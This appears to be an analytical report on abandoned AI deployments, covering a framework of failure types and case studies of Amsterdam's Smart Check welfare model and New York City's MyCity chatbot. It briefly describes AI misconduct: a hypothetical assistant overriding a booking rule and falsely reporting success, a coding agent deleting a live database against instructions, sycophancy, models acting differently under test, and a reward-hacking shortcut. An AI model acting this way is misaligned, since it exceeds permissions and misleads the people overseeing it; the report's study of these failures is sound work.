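# What Abandoned AI Deployments Reveal About Real-World Misbehaviour

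## What counts as an abandoned AI deployment and what it could show

Organisations often stop using artificial intelligence (AI) systems they have deployed. A city may take down a chatbot, a company may replace a new version of its model with the old one, or a hospital may end a trial and go back to paper. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe and found that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reported that organisations counted only 37% of their past year's initiatives as live and delivering value, though many of the rest were stuck in development rather than abandoned.

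Few abandoned AI deployments leave much of a public record, but in many of them people decided against a system after watching it handle real cases. These ended pilots and withdrawn products may be an underused source of evidence on how AI misbehaves, depending first on which endings count as abandonment and then on what the surviving records contain.

### Endings, pauses, repairs and returns

An abandoned deployment is an AI product, feature, model version, pilot or permission that its owner ended or withdrew, by choice or under order. Prototypes that never reached a customer or benefits claimant don't count, because they offer no evidence about behaviour in use. This excludes a good part of what the S&P surveys measure. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) applies "abandonment" more widely, to any decision to stop building or using a system, including one still being designed.

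The definition names five units because owners seldom end everything at once. A product is a whole service. A feature is one function inside a product, and it can be removed while the product continues. A model version is one release of the trained program at the core of the system, and replacing it with an earlier release is a rollback. A pilot is a limited trial on real cases before deciding on full use. A permission is a right to do something, such as carrying passengers on public roads without a human driver, and it can lapse while the system stays in service.

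How much one can infer depends on whether the abandoned deployment is one version of a product or the whole product. After a rollback, one can compare two versions that had mostly the same users, and whatever went wrong probably lies in the difference between them. When an owner closes a whole product, the cause could be almost anything about it.

A permanent end also differs from a pause (the owner stops the system but may resume it), a repair (the owner changes the faulty part and keeps the system running) and a return (the system comes back later, perhaps elsewhere or under another name). Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, distinguish abandonment from repair because repair improves a system, while abandonment removes that piece of automation altogether. In practice, the classification depends on whether one counts features, products, sites or whole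 programmes. Chappidi and Singh exclude the hiring-software company HireVue from their abandoned cases because it removed facial analysis from its screening tool but kept the tool. If each feature is counted separately, HireVue did abandon facial analysis. Similarly, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, so only the Tempe deployment ended. Pauses are even harder to classify, because a long pause can be distinguished from an end only as time passes.

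### Three kinds of failure

A system can fail because someone gave it the wrong goal, because it pursues the right goal badly, or because it pursues something else.

In a specification failure, the system does what its makers built or trained it to do, but that isn't what they wanted. For example, a library might want to recommend books its readers will enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to measure, so the library might instead train its model to recommend the books that bring readers back soonest, and the model could learn to recommend very short ones. The speed of return is a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the fault as a mismatch between what the designer wanted, called the ideal specification, and what the designer actually built, called the design specification.

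Unreliability means that the goal is right but the system often or unpredictably fails to meet it. For example, a pharmacy's telephone assistant might read out the correct dose in the morning and the wrong dose for the same prescription in the afternoon. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad a failure gets. Its score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have the same average success rate of 50%, but an owner can keep the first agent for the tasks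 it handles and has little choice but to check everything the second one does or switch it off.

Misaligned behaviour is the pursuit of something that the developers or users did not intend, such as flattering users or exceeding permissions. Suppose an AI office assistant is told never to touch other teams' room bookings. It finds every room taken, cancels another team's meeting, and reports that a room was free. The instruction was correct, and the assistant was competent enough to work around it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that a trained system can competently pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct. This happens because the undesired goal also earned good results in training, and it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal only in new situations.

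One event can still fit two of these descriptions. Suppose a shop trains its customer-service assistant on customer ratings, customers rate agreement highly, and the assistant starts assuring everyone that their complaint is justified. This is a specification failure because the assistant is doing what the shop trained it to do, and it is also misaligned behaviour because the shop did not want it to flatter people. Both labels can apply because "specification failure" describes the instruction and "misaligned" describes the conduct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a flawed specification as one of two sources of misalignment, the other being the mechanism that Shah and colleagues describe.

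The overlap between unreliability and misaligned behaviour is more troublesome. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper on reliability with a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Someone worried about systems exceeding their permissions would call the same event misalignment. The DeepMind paper's test for such cases counts harm as misalignment when the reason lies inside the system or its training, and as a mistake when the reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. Its example of a mistake is telling a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what information the system had, and press accounts seldom include that.

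### The case for looking at endings

Developers test models before release, mostly with benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and with prompts chosen to be difficult or to provoke bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between such tests and real use. One study it cites found that language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, found that models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

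*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why tests miss so much. Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model, their prompts are an unrepresentative sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Live use largely avoids these problems because users bring their own requests, including ones no test designer thought of, and have something at stake in the answers. Live use also exercises the parts around the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that failures can arise in data collection or in how a system is integrated with others, where testing the model alone will not find them.

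OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is an example from a company with plenty of testing capacity. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

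Withdrawals are also useful evidence because owners have reason to avoid them. An incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and reporting one takes little effort. Withdrawing a product costs its owner money and causes some embarrassment. An owner who withdraws a system because of its behaviour has usually seen more than any outsider and has judged the failure serious enough to justify the loss. However, withdrawals reveal few near misses, the failures that someone caught in time or that by luck did no harm, because owners tend to fix those quietly and keep the system running.

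### The case against

Many deployments end for reasons unrelated to the AI's behaviour, such as a budget cut, a new director with other priorities, or an election that changes who runs the city. Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons into six groups, only some of which concern what the system did. In S&P Global's 2025 survey, companies most often named data privacy, security and cost as challenges, and any of these can end a project whose outputs were good. Counting every ending as an AI failure would therefore overstate the number of failures, perhaps greatly.

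The records are also incomplete, and the gaps are not random. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, but the International AI Safety Report notes that much of this stays undisclosed. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, adds that people avoid talking about failure because planning for it makes them uncomfortable. Some owners do publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why, but they are unlikely to be typical. Generalising from them risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the members that lasted or were reported.

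Even a full list of failures would not give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on exposure, meaning how much people used the system and so how often harm could have occurred. Fifty harmful answers in a thousand conversations would be alarming, but fifty in ten million might be a better record than the human staff's. Owners rarely publish exposure figures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, lists undefined exposure among several problems that make data from deployed systems misleading. Others are that the recorded event may not represent the ability in question, the conditions of use may differ from those the claim covers, and uncontrolled differences may enter as the data accumulates. Records of ended systems can have all of these problems.

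Old deployments are more informative than their age suggests. Models improve from month to month, and nobody would now choose the technology behind a chatbot that a city closed two years ago, so some of its failures no longer matter. But a more capable model given the wrong target will probably just achieve it more efficiently, so old specification failures keep much of their relevance. Reliability has also been slow to improve. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose while reliability improved only slightly.

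The objection with the most force is that controlled tests are better at isolating causes. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then measured how often the new replies contained each kind of misbehaviour and compared the forecast with what happened after release. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. (Its forecasts of the actual rates did not, overall, beat the simple guess that nothing would change.)

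Their investigation of the errors matters more here. For one behaviour, a training shortcut that they call "calculator hacking", they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the released model produced 35.2. They then ran the released model again on its own conversations. The model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, so any remaining discrepancy had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors; with a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

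Nobody can do that with a system whose owner has switched it off and kept the logs private. When a deployment ends in the ordinary way, the model, the users, the interface and the political mood may all have changed within the same few weeks. Still, the replay method needs deployment data, and a 21-fold error shows that a simulation can badly underestimate a failure that real use brings out. Ended deployments seem better for showing that a failure can happen than for establishing how often or why it happens.

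### Four questions for each case

Given these limits, it helps to ask four separate questions about any abandoned deployment: what the system did, why it did it, why its owner ended it, and how outsiders found out.

What the system did means its outputs and actions, such as those in a transcript or crash record, before anyone labels them. Why it did it is harder to determine. The DeepMind paper argues that misalignment, for given inputs, can be assessed by examining the model alone, whereas recognising a mistake requires the wider context of use. Outsiders usually have neither the model nor the full context, so this answer tends to be the least certain of the four. The owner's reason for ending the system is a separate fact, and Johnson and colleagues caution that the motives given in public sources may be incomplete. How the public learned of a case affects everything else in the record.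 An owner writing a postmortem has the logs but also a reputation to protect, while a journalist is independent but may have only the answers to perhaps thirty test questions. Some systems stay hidden from the public for a time. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a public report revealed it.

A council might close its benefits chatbot in a round of budget cuts, a month after a local newspaper catches it quoting the wrong income limit. The newspaper's transcript would show what the chatbot did, but not whether it misread the current rules or accurately repeated an out-of-date document the council had given it, which are different kinds of failure. The council might record cost as the reason for the closure, which may be true, though the timing would be a reason to doubt it. The public would know about the income limit error because the reporter happened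 to ask about it, but would not know about any other errors the chatbot made.

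## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, 2023

Amsterdam pays social assistance to around 35,000 residents. A caseworker reads every new application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they may delay the applicant's money. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It ran the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

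Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains most of the measurements.

The city knew that such projects could go badly. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out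 of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### What the model learned to predict

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up contributions from its inputs in a way people can inspect. It used 15 data points, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. They also tried to avoid proxies for such traits, including postcodes, which can be associated with ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for closer review.

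The model was trained to predict a label assigned by the city rather than fraud itself. When a caseworker found something odd in an application, they sent it to investigators. After the investigation, the city labelled the case according to whether it had been "investigation-worthy", a process it admitted to Lighthouse Reports was prone to subjective interpretation. The city then trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to find which data points tended to go with the label. A new applicant's score therefore estimated how closely the application resembled ones that city employees had judged worth investigating.

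That label is a proxy target, and it could diverge from what the city cared about at any step in producing it. For example, if caseworkers seldom questioned people with one long-standing address, the records would contain little about errors in that group, and the model could hardly learn to find them. An honest mistake could get the same label as a deliberate lie. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab pointed out that if employees had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

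The same problem affects every error rate in this case. A false positive is an application that the model flagged but a human investigator judged not to need investigating. The city therefore measured the model's mistakes using the same kind of judgement that had produced the training labels.

### Advice and objections before the pilot

Few public bodies have prepared as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. The city assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. It also wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) mentions the handbook as one of several Dutch public-sector guides.

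The process also included human checks, which the city described in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register. After the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee would check whether it deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third person would decide on the benefit. If staff followed this procedure, the first check would have stopped some of the model's false positives before an investigation began.

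The people the model would screen were much less happy with it. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," longstanding member Anke van der Vliet told the reporters. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. They also argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

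In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Removing them partly addressed the complaint about discrimination but not the one about proportionality, because the city would have to screen the same number of honest people whichever variables it used.

### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

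The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which developers rarely do. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, as they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. This makes it unlikely that the model simply copied the caseworkers' prejudices. However, its labels came from a later stage of the process than the caseworkers' first suspicion, and other biases may have entered there.

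How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
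| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the percentages imply that about 530 needed no investigation and that the model flagged 137 of those, a false positive rate of 26%. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 403 needed no investigation and the model flagged 177 of those, a rate of 44%. Applicants who needed no investigation were therefore far more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. Yet among the people the model flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (137 of 346, or 40%) than about non-Dutch applicants (177 of 530, or 33%), so someone who cared only about the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

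The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that each group should bear equally. This is a defensible choice, but when the proportion of people who need investigating differs between two groups, it doesn't give innocent people in each group the same chance of being wrongly flagged. If the city had got both groups down to 150 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants, the false positive rates would still have been 28% for the Dutch (150 of 530) and 37% for the others (150 of 403).

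### A correction that worked on old applications

To remove the bias, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others in training. Among cases that had been worth investigating, they gave applicants with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. They did the reverse among cases that had not been worth investigating. The model had never had access to nationality, so the reweighting was meant to make it rely less on data correlated with nationality.

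This worked on the old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The city told the public in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked out cases better than staff did. Internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was informally advising the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

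Hilde Weerts, the computer scientist who wrote the Eindhoven report, criticises such corrections more generally in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in the university's magazine, Cursor. She says that if a developer asks only for equal numbers, there are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

An invented example shows how such a correction can stop working. A model uses two features, frequent changes of address and irregular income. In last year's data, among every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 60 innocent people had moved often and 80 had irregular incomes. For non-Dutch applicants, the numbers were 120 and 20 per 1,000. For simplicity, nobody has both features.

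The first version of the model flags everyone who has moved often and ignores income, so it wrongly flags 60 Dutch people and 120 non-Dutch people. After reweighting, it flags half of the people with either feature. Now it wrongly flags 70 in each group, and the developers are satisfied.

The following year, fewer non-Dutch applicants have moved often (80 instead of 120) and more Dutch applicants have irregular incomes (120 instead of 80). The same model now wrongly flags 90 Dutch people and 50 non-Dutch people. The model hasn't changed, but it is biased again, this time against Dutch applicants. The two groups had equal results the year before because the model's errors balanced out for that particular set of applicants.

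### What happened in the pilot

According to the register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, though other accounts have it starting as late as June or running into August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had mainly hoped for fewer investigations than under the old process, but it got more. Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of a flagged application deserving investigation had barely changed.

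Part of the reason is probably that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on the first population will overestimate the risk in the second. If 70 out of 1,000 new applicants needed investigating and the model wrongly flagged 26% of the rest, as the original version did with Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag about 240 people, more than three times the number who needed investigating. The city could have reduced the excess by raising the 0.56 threshold. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause.

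The final evaluation on the city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable to the model. It appears to show that the model did better than the old method, with fewer false positives, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' account seems more trustworthy, because they worked from counts of right and wrong flags that the city had calculated for them. But Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center story, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If there was no parallel screening, any comparison with caseworkers, including the journalists', relies on an earlier period and different applicants.

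"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated the sexes identically, chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 18 people, in either direction, roughly 15% of the time. The same 22% would be stronger evidence if the rate of wrong flags were higher. Either way, a few months of applications in one city is not much data for detecting differences of this size, let alone for examining migrant women or single parents separately.

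Smart Check thus seems to combine two kinds of failure. The proxy target was a flaw in the specification, and the model also predicted that target unreliably once the applicants changed. Better calibration would not have corrected the target, and the predictions might still have been unreliable with better labels.

### The dispute over stopping

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. A few months later he added a political reason, saying that other parties would rightly have criticised him if the algorithm had turned out to contain "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the team could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted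 perhaps another 12 months to improve it. In April 2024 the council members backed the alderman.

De Zwart thinks more time would have been wasted. Earlier that November he had advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. His deeper objection is to using data about past behaviour to judge what particular citizens will do. Amnesty International (2023) holds that it is practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worries that officials can "hide themselves behind digital walls" after a mistake.

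The opposite reading is that the pilot did its job, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't work and withdrew it before it could affect many more. The whole effort cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is a lot to spend on a system nobody uses, and one councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. But it is little compared with the cost of a scandal.

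Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, also finds the decision uncomfortable, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Van der Vliet says the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

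Groot Wassink conceded in 2024 that the city cannot prevent bias in its staff, because everyone has some. His letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a new pilot in which the city would check some welfare cases at random as well as those that aroused suspicion. Random checks are useful because they reveal errors among people nobody suspected, information that Smart Check's training data lacked. With them, the city could judge its caseworkers more fairly, and could have judged the model more fairly too.

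The evidence doesn't show that a fair model is impossible, because the city tested only one, with a badly placed threshold, labels of doubtful quality and a correction for a single characteristic. Weerts partly sympathises with Amnesty's view that the government should stop altogether, but still thinks a fair model should be possible in some cases if people "really do it right", though perhaps at a cost that makes other ways of preventing fraud more sensible. The Participation Council's argument about proportionality didn't depend on the results and would have applied even to a perfectly fair model.

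The pilot also worked only partly as intended. It led the city to stop using the model, but it was weaker as an experiment because it was small and apparently had no parallel group of applications screened by caseworkers. It also exposed real applicants to the model before the city had shown that its correction for bias held for new people. Investigators could have kept re-examining new applications without consequences for the applicants, as they had in 2022, and this might well have revealed the reversal of the bias before the pilot did.

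### How the record became public

In early 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the model's code and documentation under public records law. Lighthouse had spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a similar system, which turned out to be Rotterdam's. Amsterdam immediately handed over everything the reporters requested and invited them to a meeting.

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing data about individual applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials agreed to run them on the real data and return only totals, an arrangement that may be new. The journalists obtained counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic breakdowns in the training data, the 2022 test and the pilot, before and after reweighting. They used these counts to follow a single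 model from its first test to its failure, and to find the bias against parents that the city had not looked for.

The arrangement required trust because the city could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, but the overall findings were the same.

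The timing probably helped, because the request arrived before the pilot began, when officials were confident that they had built a fair system. They gave access to their files expecting them to reflect well on the city. An owner who receives the same request after a failure has much less reason to agree.

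## New York City's business chatbot, 2023 to 2026

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The following March, journalists found that it was advising businesses to break the law, but the city kept it online for almost two more years, until February 2026, after a new mayor had taken office. Officials in Amsterdam, by contrast, measured their own model's errors and stopped within months.

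The bot was part of MyCity, a website that Mayor Eric Adams had promised would be a "one-stop shop" for city services. The NYC Mayor's Office said in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) that business owners could use the bot to get "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including on how to avoid violations and fines. The office described the bot as a pilot still in beta, or public testing.

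### How a chatbot answers from documents

A language model on its own writes answers from patterns it learned in training, which may include little about one city's rules. A document-based chatbot adds a search step, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers split documents into short passages and store them in an index. When a user asks a question, the software looks for the passages closest to it in wording or meaning. It then gives the model the question and the passages, usually with instructions to answer only from the passages and link to the sources.

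Suppose a baker asks whether she can put a bench outside her shop, and the city allows this only with a permit. Each step can fail:

- **The documents.** The rule may be on the transport department's website, which nobody added to the index, or the indexed page may be out of date.
- **The filter.** Many bots have a filter to keep them on topic, and it may wrongly reject the question.
- **The search.** It may return a passage about café tables instead of benches.
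- **The writing.** The model may receive the right passage and still write that the permit is optional.

When the search finds nothing useful, the bot should decline to answer. But a model can instead answer from what it learned in training, and the baker would have no easy way to tell.

The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation publishes a yearly list of the algorithms that city agencies use. Its *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024) says that the bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and that the company Nuvalence implemented it. The office replaced the model with the newer GPT-4o during 2024, according to *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). In March 2025 the office added articles written for 311, the city's information line. The city has not published a technical account of how the search worked,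 what instructions the model received or why particular answers were wrong.

### The 2024 tests

The first public tests appeared on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, which the non-profit newsroom The Markup published with the local outlets THE CITY and Documented. The reporters asked questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might have. The bot wrongly said that buildings don't have to accept Section 8 vouchers, the federal rent subsidies for low-income tenants. City law forbids turning tenants away because of their source of income, except in some small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives. The bot also wrongly said that employers could take workers' tips, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage.

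The bot also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and conceal the prices of funeral services. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then ran her own tests. The bot told her that landlords could lock out tenants and charge residential tenants any rent they liked.

The bot's answers also varied. It once told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, it told all ten no. If the bot had been equally likely to give either answer, ten noes in a row would have happened about once in a thousand tries. The bot therefore seems to have had a stable error with an occasional correct answer. Repeating the question would have shown that its answers were fairly consistent, but would not have revealed the error.

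The voucher and tip errors may have had different causes. Quartz pointed out that the city's website said discrimination against people with rental assistance had been illegal since 2008, but that information may not have been in the business pages that the bot searched. Federal law doesn't generally require landlords to take vouchers, so a model that relied on its general knowledge might well have answered that landlords could refuse them. This is a guess, but it would explain why the error was so stable.

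The chatbot's error about tips looks more like a failure in writing the answer than in searching for information. According to Wilkins, a correspondent for the technology site Futurism, the bot cited information about reporting tips and then concluded, "therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion". The information was apparently relevant, but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

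### Almost two more years online

Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong and left the bot up. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the online map service MapQuest, which had also made mistakes early on and then improved.

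Within days of the investigation, the city changed the warnings on the bot's page. The page had already said that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It now described the bot more prominently as a beta product and told visitors to check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* reports that the bot said yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. That same week, the bot told Offenhartz that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten, as long as it assessed the damage and informed the customers.

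Adams's defence has some merit, because live use does reveal failures that tests miss, and the city later improved some of the answers. But these errors could have been found before launch. Vouchers, tips and cash are ordinary subjects for a business adviser, and a few journalists found the mistakes by asking about them. A lawyer from each relevant department could have done the same. When auditors later asked for evidence of testing, the technology office gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

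Learning from users also requires users to notice mistakes, and the people most likely to notice them already know the answer and don't need to ask. A restaurant owner who asks whether she can refuse cash presumably doesn't know, and may well rate a confident false reply as helpful.

Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the City Council in September 2024 that his office recorded the questions people asked and the accuracy of the answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). Outsiders first learned what some of these records contained when the city's chief auditor examined them.

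### The comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the whole website, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The chatbot was a small part of the site, but the audit contains the best public measurements of it.

The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The bot replied that it had no information on that, because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When the auditors asked again, they got a detailed answer. Small changes in wording, even "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the response. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

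The technology office had itself reviewed 48 user questions that the bot should have answered, and found that it had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the current mayor was. It isn't clear how the office chose the 48, so 23 in 48 may not be the overall rate at which the bot turned away reasonable questions.

The office claimed that more than 95% of the bot's answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of questions "recorded" instead of the number asked. The auditors divided by the number asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors don't explain why some questions went unrecorded. Their lower figures are fairer if most of those questions were failures, but the office had some reason to leave them out if most were stray messages.

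Both calculations rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate, and the office left out responses it had marked as having "Room for Improvement". Its August report recorded no inconsistent responses. The auditors found inconsistency by asking the same question twice, but it will rarely show up in a log where most questions appear only once.

User ratings were even less informative. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all responses, which gives about 2.25% but counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage may not represent all users either, because people who rate answers may be unusually annoyed. If each rating concerned one answer, the true share of unsatisfactory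 answers could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%.

The audit provides rare usage data, showing that the bot received about 35 questions a day in a city with over 200,000 small businesses. On the auditors' accuracy figures, roughly three to five questions a day did not get an accurate answer. Nobody has established how many people acted on a false answer, or what harm it did them.

### Why and when the city removed it

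Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. At a press conference late that month, he called the chatbot, which cost about half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read its reporting with THE CITY and suggested cutting the bot to save money.

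The bot was still answering questions when The Markup reported the announcement. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended". The technology office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists the bot as decommissioned in February, so it probably went offline between 1 and 4 February 2026.

Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the budget gap, and Mamdani conceded that saving it could not close the gap. It may not have been a yearly saving. The Markup could not find out what the bot cost to maintain, but it reported that building the foundations cost nearly $600,000, which is close to the mayor's figure. If he meant that sum, the city had already spent most of the money. The contracts might settle the question, but NBC New York reporters were still waiting for them in March 2026 after more than two years of requests,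 according to Hoodline's *Mamdani's Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026).

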